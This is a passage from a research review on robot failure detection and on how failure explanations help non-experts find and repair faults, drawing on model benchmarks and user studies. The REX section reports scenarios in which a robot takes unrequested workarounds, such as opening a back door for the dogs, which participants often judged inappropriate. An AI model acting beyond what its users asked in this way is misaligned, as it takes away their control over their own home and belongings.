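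*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* presents ARMOR, a model designed to describe failures in free-form text. ARMOR learns from success-or-failure labels, which a warehouse robot's logs supply automatically, and from a much smaller number of explanations written by people. It has separate outputs for the verdict and the explanation, which makes the verdict more accurate but means the two can disagree. ARMOR therefore works in rounds. In each round, it receives the images again along with its previous verdict and explanation, and revises both.

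Training begins with correct labels as the previous answers, which teaches ARMOR to keep what is right. It then practises on its own earlier answers, which teaches it to fix what is wrong. In use, ARMOR runs three independent attempts and keeps the one with the lowest score

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{H}_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{explanation}}$$

where each $\mathcal{H}$ is an entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. A low score means a confident answer. The rounds stop when the score no longer falls, or after four.

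The team compared ARMOR with Claude 3.7, a general model from 2025 that was given three worked examples, and with ordinary fine-tuning using only the examples that had explanations, as in AHA. Each cell gives the detection score and then the explanation score, which a language model again assigns by comparing answers.

| Test set | Failure types | Claude 3.7 | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
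| RLBench (simulated) | Same as in training | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.72 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | Same as in training | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.67 |
| Sparrow (real warehouse) | Include new types | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.50 |
| ARMBench (real warehouse) | Include new types | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.70 |

All four sets have equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score 0.5 on detection. ARMOR was nearly perfect in one simulator but wrong about a quarter of the time in both warehouses, where real failures were more varied. On ARMBench, its explanations were only about as good as those of Claude 3.7, which was given three examples instead of thousands.

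More explanations written by people would probably help. With 100 of them from ARMBench, ARMOR's explanation score on that dataset was 0.43. The score was 0.70 with 600, the number used in the table, and 0.83 with 1,500. Logs can supply any number of verdicts, but explanation quality still depended on people watching videos and writing explanations.

A model that describes failures freely can also settle on the wrong cause. In one ARMBench run, the book's cover fell off when a robot picked it up. ARMOR correctly reported a failure in every round, but it first explained that the arm had collided with something, then that the robot had put the item in the wrong place. It kept the second explanation and never mentioned the damage. The model became less uncertain over the rounds but got no closer to the cause. A warehouse worker who trusted its explanation would look for a misplaced book and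 might put the damaged one back on the shelf.

### Failures that nobody planted

Real policies fail in ways that no list covers, so it matters where a test set's failures come from. Pacaud and colleagues checked their failure types by running a trained policy on 92 simulated tasks and classifying three failures from each. The mix of types was similar to that of the failures they had manufactured. However, the classification was their own, so this result is weak evidence about failures that fit none of their types.

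The execution examples in UR5-Fail are a better test because they come from a policy that controlled a real arm autonomously, and people labelled the outcomes. Guardian and GPT-4o tied at 0.77 on these examples. Guardian's advantage on UR5-Fail came from the planning examples, which Pacaud and colleagues had made with the same method as the training data.

Guardian is also more likely to miss a failure than to mistake a success for one. Across four test sets, it recognised 91% of successful executions but only 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of cases where nothing moved and 89% of missed grasps or pushes, but only 61% of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Such failures leave a scene that looks finished, and are also easy for an owner to overlook.

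The door experiment by Bonin and colleagues adds failures that fit none of these lists, because the key hand and the pushing hand can each move correctly while the timing between them is wrong. They asked Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which hand had been late, phrasing the question three ways. They scored how well the answers separated late attempts from weak pushes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a late key hand, the score ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on the phrasing.

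A simple classifier could identify the late hand from the model's internal activations with a score of about 0.98, whichever hand it was, so the model already had the information. When the model first saw a successful attempt on the same door, its typical score rose from 0.50 to 0.97 for the key hand and from 0.60 to 0.79 for the pushing hand. Other systems could easily try showing a success alongside the failure, although this evidence comes from one simulated task with scripted movements.

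No amount of training would let a model answer one of their questions. When the key hand was late, the door could not open, so the recording could not show whether the push would have been strong enough. The force required was hidden and varied between attempts. A robot that always named a single cause and applied the matching correction fixed 211 of 386 failures within two tries. One that corrected the obvious fault first and, if that failed, corrected both timing and force fixed 297, the same number as a robot that was told the true cause. An honest explanation would be "The key turned too late, and the push may also have been too weak." None of the training sets described above rewards an answer like that, because they give each failure one definite label.

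### When no person reads the explanation

Most of these models produce explanations for another program to use. Duan and colleagues passed AHA's explanations to one language model that revised the reward function for a simulated robot and to another that rewrote plans. Pacaud and colleagues fed Guardian's reasoning to a planner. Ye and colleagues used RoboFAC's suggestions to guide a vision-language-action model on a real arm, which raised its success rate across four tasks by 29.1% in relative terms. A 2026 paper, *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, moves further from language with a system that, according to Bonin and colleagues, turns its diagnosis into visual corrections for a policy.

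*FailSafe* shows that a model trained to correct failures may explain very little in words. Its generator spoils simulated runs by shifting the gripper, rotating it or making it stall. It then searches for a movement that would rescue the run and replays the task to confirm that it works. This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and recovery movements from three tasks with cubes. The trained model checks the arm every ten steps and outputs the current subgoal, the type of failure and a recovery movement, given as seven numbers. The numbers specify how far to move, which a sentence such as "move left" would not.

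On 1,712 new examples from the same generator, the model detected failures with a score of 0.91 and named the exact failure type 84% of the time, compared with 0.70 and 20% for GPT-4o. One model that always answered "no failure" scored 0.24, so always answering "failure" would have scored 0.76, higher than GPT-4o. With the model's help, a weak policy completed 28 of 75 simulated attempts instead of 11, and a strong one completed 74 instead of 68. The gains were smaller with a different arm, and all the tests were in simulation.

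Writing explanations for a program has advantages. The result is easy to measure, because the task either succeeds or fails. A wrong diagnosis may waste only a few seconds and another attempt.

A higher success rate is weak evidence that the explanations are right. Pacaud and colleagues tested a real robot arm on three tasks, and in half the attempts a person moved or swapped an object partway through. The arm could retry up to three times whenever a checking model reported a failure.

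| Checking model | Undisturbed attempts completed | Disturbed attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Original model, no failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained, verdict only | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Trained, with reasoning (Guardian) | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Even the untrained checker greatly improved results on the disturbed attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying again. The version with reasoning completed three more undisturbed and five more disturbed attempts than the one that gave only verdicts. These differences are small, and the reasoning also makes the verdicts more accurate, so the experiment can't show how much access to the reasoning helped the planner.

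Programs also need explanations to cover fewer kinds of cause than people do. In the manufactured failures, the robot is almost always at fault, because the generators change only its movements, its plan or the instruction paired with its images. The lists of failures therefore leave out causes like the milk hidden behind a cereal box, the warped cube and the greasy table leg. They also leave out wrong objectives, since every training question assumes that the instruction is what the person wants. This bias suits a policy, which can correct only its own movements. A person can move the box or throw the cube away, but would need some other source to learn that the box or the cube was the problem.

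## What must an explanation contain for a non-expert to find the fault?

A person who learns that a box is hiding the milk can move the box, but it is less clear how much a robot has to explain. It might name only the step that failed, add the steps completed before it, or give the reason for the failure. In 2021, Das and colleagues wrote explanations by hand with different combinations of these elements and measured which ones helped people without robotics training name the cause and the repair. The furniture robots that asked for a white table leg had already identified the repair they needed, but here the robot could only describe its problem, and the person had to work out the repair.

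### Five versions of one explanation

Das and colleagues used a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, whose task was to carry an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They induced failures with six causes, such as a missing or hidden object, an object too far away or too close to others, or a controller malfunction. Combining the six causes with five objects gave 30 failures.

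Each participant belonged to one of five groups. The table shows what each group read when the robot could not see its target.

| Group | Ingredients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No text |
| Action | The step that failed | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Context | The failed step and the reason for it | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
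| Action with history | The last successful step and the failed step | The robot had finished looking over the objects around it "but could not find the desired object." |
| Context with history | The last successful step, the failed step and the reason | The action-with-history sentence, plus "because the desired object is hidden from view." |

The researchers recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first watched three videos of the robot succeeding. They then saw six failures, one for each cause, without any explanation, and named the cause and a repair for each failure. Finally, they did the same for twelve new failures, with the type of explanation their group received. The researchers assumed that the ten people who got everything right before reading any explanation were not novices, and excluded them. That left 70 people,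 in groups of 13 to 15.

The researchers scored answers with the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For a given cause, precision $P$ is the share of a person's answers naming that cause that were right, and recall $R$ is the share of failures with that cause that the person identified. Someone who answered "hidden from view" for all twelve failures would identify both failures with that cause, so recall would be 1. But the other ten answers would be wrong, so precision would be 2/12 and the F1 score for that cause would be 0.29. The benefit of an explanation was the rise in a person's score from the unexplained to the explained failures.

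### The reason matters most

Das and colleagues tested the effect of context by pooling the two groups that read it and comparing them with the others. They tested history the same way.

| Comparison | Naming the cause | Naming the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Context, overall effect | $p = 0.0018$ | Short of significance |
| Context against no explanation | $p = 0.0012$ | $p = 0.007$ |
| Context against action only | $p = 0.014$ | No significant difference reported |
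| History, overall effect | $p = 0.04$ | $p = 0.25$ |
| History against no explanation | $p = 0.003$ | $p = 0.006$ |

Context clearly helped people name the cause, even compared with an explanation that mentioned only the robot's actions. This is partly because the context sentence states the cause, so a person who reads that the object is hidden from view only has to repeat it. The gains were less certain for naming the repair, which also requires working out what would fix the problem.

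The evidence for history is weaker than it appears from the table. The significant comparisons are with people who read nothing, and about half of the people in the pooled history groups had also read the context, so their improvement may have come from the context. Including history makes sense because a robot that has finished scanning the table probably has a working camera, which narrows the search, but these comparisons do not isolate that benefit.

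*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) tested the same ingredients with a different robot and analysed 238 sets of responses, more than three times as many as the 2021 study. Participants watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its missions at a gas station. Each person chose the cause of a failure from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal.

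When its battery was low, the action-with-history group read that the robot had set out, slowed to a stop and could not continue. The context groups also read that it had been "working hard previously and was low on power". The table compares each group with the control group.

| Explanation | Change in correct answers | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Slightly worse, not significant | Little difference |
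| Action with history | Slightly worse, not significant | Higher |
| Context | Better | Higher |
| Context with history | Better | Higher |

Explanations that gave history without context made people more confident in their answers but no more likely to be right. The text repeated what they had just watched on video, which may have felt like confirmation. People who are sure of the wrong cause have little reason to look for another, and Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in practice.

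Both explanations with context improved correctness over all three versions without it, but neither was significantly better than the other. Adding history to context produced the highest average trust in the robot, though this was significantly higher only than in the control and action groups. An explanation meant to help someone find a fault therefore needs to include the reason for the failure, and history is at best a useful addition.

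### Faults that leave no trace in the scene

People can sometimes see why a robot failed. Das and colleagues therefore separated external failures, which have visible causes such as one object behind another, from internal ones, which usually come from the robot's hardware or software and have no visible cause.

| Measure | External failures | Internal failures |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the cause: any effect of explanations | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.003$ |
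| Naming the cause: context with history against none | $p = 0.027$ | $p = 0.0018$ |
| Naming the repair: any effect of explanations | $p = 0.083$ | $p = 0.061$ |
| Naming the repair: context with history against none | No significant difference reported | $p = 0.044$ |

The researchers conclude that full explanations are especially valuable for internal failures. That makes sense, since an owner can see a box in front of the milk but not a controller error. But a smaller $p$ value does not by itself mean a larger benefit, and the paper reports no direct test of whether explanations helped more with one kind of failure than the other.

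Another way to expose hidden causes is to let people question the robot. In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues observe that some of the information needed to find a fault is hidden from the user. They tested two ways of giving people access to the robot's internal reasoning, question-answering and visual explanations, with 64 online participants and twelve simulated tabletop failures. According to a summary of the results, *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, people identified failures more accurately when they could ask questions, with or without the visual explanations, than when they had neither. With question-answering, the robot does not have to predict which facts users are missing, though users have to think of the right question.

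### Training a program to write the explanation

Hand-written explanations are practical only for a small set of known failures, so Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the context-with-history version. The network has two parts. The first, the encoder, reads the names of the objects near the robot one at a time and updates a running summary:

$$h_i = \mathrm{GRU}(x_i, h_{i-1})$$

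Here $x_i$ is the name of the $i$th object, $h_i$ is the summary after processing it, and GRU is a type of network that controls how much of the old summary to keep. The program then adds the target object and a list of measurements, including the robot's speed, its distance from the target, the target's distance from other objects, and whether each action is in progress, complete or failed. The second part, the decoder, turns all this into a sentence, generating one word at a time.

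The training data came from 60 simulated failures in the kitchen. To test whether the network worked in a new setting, the researchers used 12 failures in a simulated office with different objects and locations. Each simulation ended with ten moments when the robot was stuck and retrying, so the office failures provided 120 test explanations. A sentence counted as correct only if it matched the reference word for word.

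The network averaged 81.81% across the six causes. It often confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which need different repairs. If the cup is too far away but the explanation says it is too close to other objects, the owner will clear a space around it and the robot still won't be able to reach it. The network also sometimes described controller errors as one of these two problems. This is a worse mistake for the user, because a controller error is hard to see and the owner might rearrange the counter several times before suspecting the robot.

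In a second study, 41 people in three groups of 12 to 15 saw the office failures with the network's explanations, hand-written explanations or no explanations. The researchers had recruited 45 people and again excluded those with perfect scores at the start.

| Comparison | Naming the cause | Naming the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Network against no explanation | $p = 0.00049$ | $p = 0.060$ |
| Hand-written against no explanation | Not stated | $p = 0.038$ |
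| Network against hand-written | $p = 0.97$ | $p = 0.974$ |

Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones, but a comparison between such small groups could easily miss a real difference. The test also favoured the network, because the researchers trained ten versions and chose the one that did best on the same 12 office failures that participants then saw. Participants therefore probably read fewer wrong explanations than the average accuracy would imply.

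### Finding the failure in a recording

In these studies the robot had already stopped at the point of failure. A person reviewing a longer recording also has to find the moment of failure. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* tested this with RONAR, which narrates a home robot's sensor records, on recordings of a real robot. The 24 participants watched four runs in which the robot tried to put a cup in a sink. The robot failed during navigation in two runs, while handling the cup in one, and while detecting an object in one.

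Each participant used four displays:

- plain video from the robot's camera
- video with graphs of all the joint and base readings
- video with RONAR's selected frames and the robot's current step, but no narration
- the full RONAR display, with the narration added

Participants typed the time of the failure, and their answer counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance. They then saw the true time and explained the failure in one or two sentences. Three robotics experts graded these explanations independently. This is a harder test than choosing from a list, because participants aren't shown a set of possible causes.

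The paper claims that narration improved both accuracy and speed, but it later describes accuracy as similar to that with plain video, with much less time spent. The safer conclusion is only that narration saved time. The graphs of sensor readings did not improve accuracy, probably because a joint reading helps only someone who knows what it should have been.

The study was carefully designed but small. The researchers matched the four displays with the four failures in all 24 possible ways and gave each participant a different arrangement. Each person used each display once, so the accuracy for each display is based on 24 answers, and a single answer changes it by about four percentage points. Most participants were young and highly educated. Few knew this particular robot, but their experience of robotics varied widely, and some would not count as non-experts.

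The same people also rated narrations without diagnosing anything. RONAR's narrations scored 4.50 out of 5 overall, and those GPT-4o wrote directly from the raw readings scored 4.13. In the separate test against expert labels, GPT-4o's narrations explained failures noticeably less well. Readers can't be expected to notice this from the text, so rating narrations is a poor substitute for asking people to find the fault.

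### Words that language models choose

RONAR's study used a model from 2024. Ekpo and colleagues' 2026 browser game provides more recent evidence, although its messages were requests for help. In one task, players had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak", and only some players saw the names as labels on the parts. The table shows how often players succeeded, grouped by how the person who wrote the request described the parts.

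| Wording of the request | Players with labels | Players without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour or shape | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A name was almost useless to people who couldn't match it to anything. Adding a visible feature helped players without labels a great deal and players with labels only a little. The writers chose their own wording, so better writers may simply have been more likely to mention colours and shapes. The difference is still large enough that a failure explanation should probably include "the black disc on top" as well as "the LiDAR".

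Missing information mattered much less when players could discover it for themselves. In a building-search task, each room's name appeared when a player entered it, and players who had the names from the start did not do significantly better ($p = 0.38$). Ekpo and colleagues recommend that requests prioritize facts the helper can't easily learn during the task. The same principle would explain why it is so valuable for an explanation to include the reason for an invisible fault.

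The researchers also had three current language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write one request for each of eight scenes. Seventy people acted on them in 560 trials. Players with reference information succeeded in 73.9% of trials, and players without it in 57.5%. The researchers did not tell the models to write for a particular audience, and doing so might have narrowed this gap. In all four tasks, players without reference information did better with the models' requests than earlier players had with human-written ones. In connecting parts, for instance, they succeeded in 63% of trials, against 46% for the earlier players. The two sets of trials were separate, so the difference may have other causes.

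One wording may not suit every reader. Ekpo and colleagues adapted the two scoring rules from the furniture robots to choose among the human-written requests. The rule that considered only the task information picked requests that worked for 87.5% of informed players and 25% of uninformed ones. The rule that also predicted whether a listener would succeed raised the rate for uninformed players to 62.5%, but lowered it to the same level for informed ones. These percentages are rough because there were only eight scenes, but they are a reason to adapt an explanation to its reader.

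There is less evidence on explanations of causes written by language models. Love and colleagues describe a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones made from templates. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) presents a system that gives a language model information from the robot's own software modules. In its tests, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was correct on about 79% of errors in the robot's stored facts and in about 78% of its recovery suggestions. A model working from images alone did considerably worse. These scores measure whether the text was correct, and the paper leaves the question of whether people find the explanations helpful to a future user study.

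Images alone are often not enough to diagnose the faults that people most need help with. Pathak and Krishna asked six vision-language models to diagnose failures, including failed grasps whose causes were mostly invisible to a camera. Three models declined to name a cause for almost every failure, and the other three almost always named one. Neither group did better than always guessing the most common cause, and the models' behaviour depended largely on the layout of the prompt. None of them distinguished failures they had enough evidence to diagnose from those they did not, so a non-expert could not tell from their answers which ones to trust.

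### More than one thing wrong

Each failure in the 2021 study had one cause and one accepted repair. RONAR likewise selected recordings with exactly one failure each. This makes answers easy to score but leaves out cases where a robot has several problems at once.

*SPINE* (2026) planted software, hardware and combined faults in a pair of two-armed robots. It compared an AI debugging system with human operators, seven on one robot and nine on the other, who had a capable coding agent. On one robot, the system resolved more faults than the operators, mainly when the fault involved software. On the other, the operators fixed nearly every fault, and the system's main advantage was speed. The system ran each scenario only a few times, and operators with a coding agent differ greatly from a homeowner whose robot has stopped.

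Two cut-down versions of the system still fixed every software-only fault but left some faults unresolved when hardware was involved. *SPINE* attributes the difference to information about the specific robot and guidance on physical checks, which connect a software diagnosis to something a person can do by hand. In such cases, naming the cause would not be enough, and naming only one of several causes could mislead. Suppose a robot has a loose cable and a wrong software setting. If the explanation mentions only the cable, the owner may reconnect it correctly, see that the robot still doesn't move, and conclude that the cable was never the problem.

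## Do explanations help people work with a robot that keeps failing?

In the studies of hidden milk cartons and stalled inspection robots, people chose answers on a screen, where mistakes had no consequences. Someone who shares a room with a robot has to get up and do the repair, and may have to do it again when the same failure comes back. An explanation could help that person complete the repair, finish it sooner, or think better of the robot, but it doesn't always do all three. In Tellex and colleagues' furniture trial, specific requests clearly improved people's ratings of the robots but not the speed of their help.

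### Filling a shelf with a robot

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people stock a shelf with Baxter, a two-armed robot that used only one arm. The participants had never worked physically with a robot, and nobody told them it might fail. In each of four rounds, the person took four household objects from a basket and laid them on a table, and the robot tried to move each one to the shelf. It moved seven of the sixteen objects alone and needed the person's help with the other nine.

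| Failure | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | The object does not fit in the gripper | Put the object into the gripper by hand |
| Carry | The object is too heavy for the arm | Take the object back and put it on the shelf |
| Place | The arm cannot reach the lower shelf | Take the object back and put it on the lower shelf |

The researchers had programmed these failures, so the explanations were always true, unlike many of those in the previous sections. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) report in their design paper, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, that they picked objects that would not give the failure away when a person handled them. The robot acted out each failure and shook its head. With a heavy box, for instance, it lifted the arm and then let it sink.

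The robot then spoke at one of three levels of detail, based on those in Das and colleagues' study. For a place failure, the levels were as follows.

| Level | Account of the failure | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "I can't place the object" | "Place it for me" |
| Medium | Adds the cause: the destination is out of the arm's reach | "Can you place the object for me?" |
| High | Adds the last step that worked: "I can carry the object" | Asks the person to put it "on the shelf location that is out of my reach" |

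The high level adds a more exact request as well as more history, so a better result at that level could come from either.

### Where detail helped

Three of the study's five groups began with high-level explanations, so 33 people heard those in the first round, while 11 heard medium-level ones and 11 heard low-level ones. The effect of the wording depended on the failure.

Everyone who heard the low or high version of the explanation fixed the pick failure. A person can see a gripper failing to close around a bag, and the request to hand over the bag is easy to follow whatever caused the failure.

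When the robot failed to place the object, 2 of 11 people with the low version succeeded, compared with 20 of 33 with the high version, a significant difference. Khanna and colleagues think people understood that the robot couldn't place it but not that the lower shelf was the problem, so they put the object on the upper shelf, which would have made the job look finished to them.

The medium version did unexpectedly badly on the carry failure. Only 6 of 11 people succeeded, compared with 9 of 11 for the low version and 32 of 33 for the high one. People who heard the medium version were also significantly slower than either other group. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can get in the way if it does not point to a cause or a repair. But the medium version did give the cause, which was that the object was too heavy. Only the high version told people to put the object on the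 shelf, so some of the others may have taken the box and waited. That can't fully explain the result, because the low version's request, "Carry it for me", was just as vague as the medium one. With 11 people in the medium group, part of the dip may be chance.

### When the same failure returns

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether a robot can say less as failures repeat. Three groups heard the same level of detail in every round. For a fourth group, the detail decreased gradually from high to medium to low to no speech. For a fifth, it dropped from high to low after the first round and stayed low.

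The table below gives the number of people, out of 11, who fixed each failure in the last two rounds. The paper's own table seems to have the labels of these rounds swapped, because its figures match the written results only if the labels are exchanged, so this version follows the written results. The swap changes little for the groups with a fixed level.

| Group | Carry, round 3 | Carry, round 4 | Place, round 3 | Place, round 4 |
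|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 10 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Always medium | 11 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Always high | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow decay (low in round 3, no speech in round 4) | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rapid decay (low in both rounds) | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

For carry failures, more detailed explanations no longer helped by the third round. By then, nearly everyone knew what to do with a heavy box, even those who had only heard "Carry it for me."

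For place failures, more detailed explanations kept helping. The group that always heard the low-detail version had 2 successes in each of the first, third and fourth rounds, so encountering the same pen box again did not improve their results. The wording gave them no reason to suspect that they had used the wrong shelf. By an exact test on these counts, the gap between 2 and 8 successes would arise about 3% of the time if the wording made no difference.

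In the third round, the two groups whose explanations got shorter heard the same low-level words as the always-low group, but 5 people in one and 7 in the other succeeded, compared with 2 in the always-low group. One would expect this if people remembered the fuller explanation from the first round. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a short explanation works better after a long one, but the differences in success were not significant, and they rejected their hypothesis that the decaying groups would do better. They also report that the rapid-decay group fixed place failures faster than the always-low group ($p = 0.0386$), but the overall test reported with this result has $p = 0.2903$. The same statistics appear earlier in the paper for a test of satisfaction, so there is probably a misprint, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

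Their measure of speed also starts only when the robot finishes speaking, so it leaves out listening time, which is the main thing a shorter explanation would save.

By the fourth round the slow-decay group had only the robot's gestures, and its successes with the pen box fell from 5 to 2. Head shakes evidently weren't enough to show which shelf was meant, even to people who had heard the full reason three rounds before. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) compared four ways of explaining four types of failure in an in-person study with 24 participants. People preferred speech to gestures and visual cues because it was more humanlike. This preference concerns the robot's manner, but it is consistent with the pen box result.

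After every round, participants answered eight questions about whether the explanations were understandable, complete and useful. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between levels in the first round or between strategies in the last two. The paper's abstract links satisfaction to what people had heard earlier, but its tests don't support this. The always-low group put the pen box in the wrong place nine times out of eleven but was about as satisfied as everyone else, so ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

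### Explaining before the failure

All these explanations came after a failure, but some failures can be predicted. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, programmed a Fetch robot to collect a screw from a bin and put it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. They added "assumption checkers" to the robot's behaviour tree. These tests run during the task and check, for example, that the camera image is up to date. If an assumption fails, the robot can explain the problem before it attempts the action that depends on that assumption.

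The researchers filmed three versions of the robot, each using a fixed template:

- The baseline announced, "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive version waited for an action to fail and then named the failed subgoal and the failed action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- The proactive version named the broken assumption and the subgoal that it would prevent.

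In the videos, an experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it while the robot was reaching for it, or left the caddy out of reach. Each of 186 online participants watched three videos, which together covered every version and every failure, and chose the cause from a list.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Right cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
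| Right cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Trust in the robot (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

The proactive version did best on every measure, and 127 of the 186 people preferred it. But it differed from the reactive version in both timing and content, since only the proactive version gave the underlying cause, and the study can't separate the two effects. The timing ratings don't isolate the effect of timing either, because people rated the reactive robot's timing significantly better than the baseline's even though both spoke at the same moment. They seem to have been more patient with a robot that had something to tell them.

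The reactive explanation could also mislead people while being literally true. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard that the robot had failed to detect a screw concluded that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't see. On a factory floor, they would have checked the camera or the lighting when the bin needed filling. When the bin had moved, people were no more accurate with the reactive explanation than with the baseline, though across the whole study it raised their confidence. Robb and colleagues found the same pattern with their inspection robot.

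An early warning could prevent a wasted attempt and reduce waiting, but this study didn't measure either effect because nobody repaired anything. Every warning in the videos was also correct, whereas in practice false alarms could outnumber real ones. At the 42% false-alarm rate of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's cube-stacking robot, a robot that predicted all 10 failures in 100 drops would also give about 38 false warnings. Some participants thought a robot should first try to fix the problem itself, and one considered a short delay reasonable if the robot was "trying to troubleshoot or recalibrate".

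### Explaining a workaround

A robot that troubleshoots may end up doing something its owner didn't ask for. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied robots that find a workaround when they cannot carry out a request. They call this a repair, although the robot does it, not the person. In one of their stories, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot to keep off it, so the robot puts the groceries on the table.

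In their online study, 162 people each read one of six such stories and judged four versions of the robot's response. In the last three versions, the robot found a workaround, and its explanation became fuller from one version to the next.

| Robot's response | Found its action appropriate | Found its explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, explains nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Workaround, names the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
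| Workaround, gives the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Workaround, gives the reasons for the conflict and the workaround | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were also higher with a workaround, and higher still when the explanation gave reasons. The explanation changed how people judged the robot's action. One participant who was told only that their request clashed with "existing rules" wanted to know which rules. People who were given the reasons could see that the robot had moved the groceries on purpose. The online study had no version with a workaround and no explanation, so it can't show how much of the first increase came from the workaround and how much from the explanation.

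In about a quarter of the responses to the two fullest explanations, participants wrote that the details helped them understand what the robot could do and how to phrase later requests. This would be especially useful with a robot that keeps failing, because its owner might stop asking for things it can't do. Lee and colleagues did not test whether anyone's requests improved.

A good explanation did not make a bad workaround acceptable. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of responses called this inappropriate. In another, it moved flowers from the living-room vase to fill the one in the dining room, and 52% called this inappropriate. In a third, it couldn't clean the table and cleaned the counter instead because it knew the user's routine. Here 37% called the workaround inappropriate, and some of these respondents asked how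 the robot knew their routine.

### When the stakes are high

Lee and colleagues then brought 24 people into a room with Temi, a mobile social robot, and gave them stories built around these objections. In the stories about safety, seven of eight participants considered the risk severe, and five wanted the robot to stop and ask before it tried anything. They also wanted a prompt, detailed explanation so they could decide what to do next. When a mistake only left toys badly sorted, people were content for the robot to carry on, give a short summary and offer more if asked. When it had spilled the groceries, they wished it had stopped at the door. On privacy, many preferred to set limits in advance and let the robot act within them. These preferences come from interviews with eight people per topic, none of whom had to act on an explanation in a real emergency.

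*What's at Stake?* (Melsión, Stower and colleagues, 2023) examined the same issue with more people but in less depth. Each of 335 online participants read one of 12 short scenarios, set in healthcare or industry, with high or low stakes. The robot gave no explanation, a feature-based explanation naming the factors behind its decision, or a counterfactual explanation describing what would have led to a different decision. Both kinds of explanation improved people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the robot's performance, but not their moral trust in it. Without an explanation, people who read a high-stakes scenario rated both their understanding and their performance trust significantly lower than people who read a low-stakes one. The researchers conclude that explanations matter when stakes are high but not when they are low.

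That conclusion holds for ratings, but the pen box is a reason not to extend it to repairs. Choosing between two shelves carried little risk, yet either 2 or 8 of 11 people chose the right one, depending on the wording. If designers gave full explanations only in dangerous situations, many harmless failures would go unrepaired. A better rule would also depend on whether a person can work out the repair by looking.

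### Templates or generated sentences

The example about the screw reads awkwardly because LeMasurier and colleagues' templates reused the names of steps in the robot's program. One participant asked for a grammatically correct explanation. The researchers planned to compare their templates with text from a large language model, which would fix the grammar.

People don't always prefer explanations with better grammar. In the study that Love, Andriella and Alenyà describe, participants rated templates above a language model's explanations, whereas players in Ekpo and colleagues' study did well with generated requests. Neither study compared the two kinds of wording on an actual repair.

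Length is a particular problem for speech. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* compares generated explanations with narratives taken directly from a robot's knowledge base. The generated explanations were generally shorter and clearer, but a few at the more detailed settings were poor. One had 941 words, which would take a robot about six minutes to say at an ordinary speaking pace, and it scored far worse for readability than the narrative it was meant to simplify. The paper recommends that users check the output for their own case and adjust the prompts, and acknowledges that a user study would give a more complete assessment.

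### Outside the laboratory

The shelf study covered four rounds, with the same experimenters close by. A robot in a home or a care centre might fail over weeks, in front of people with their own routines and worries. In *When to explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) ran a field study of failure explanations for older adults and found that people's preferences were unstable and depended on context. Users' opinions reflected both what the robot could do and the values and organisation of the place where it worked. The researchers argue that a technical failure can't be separated from that setting.

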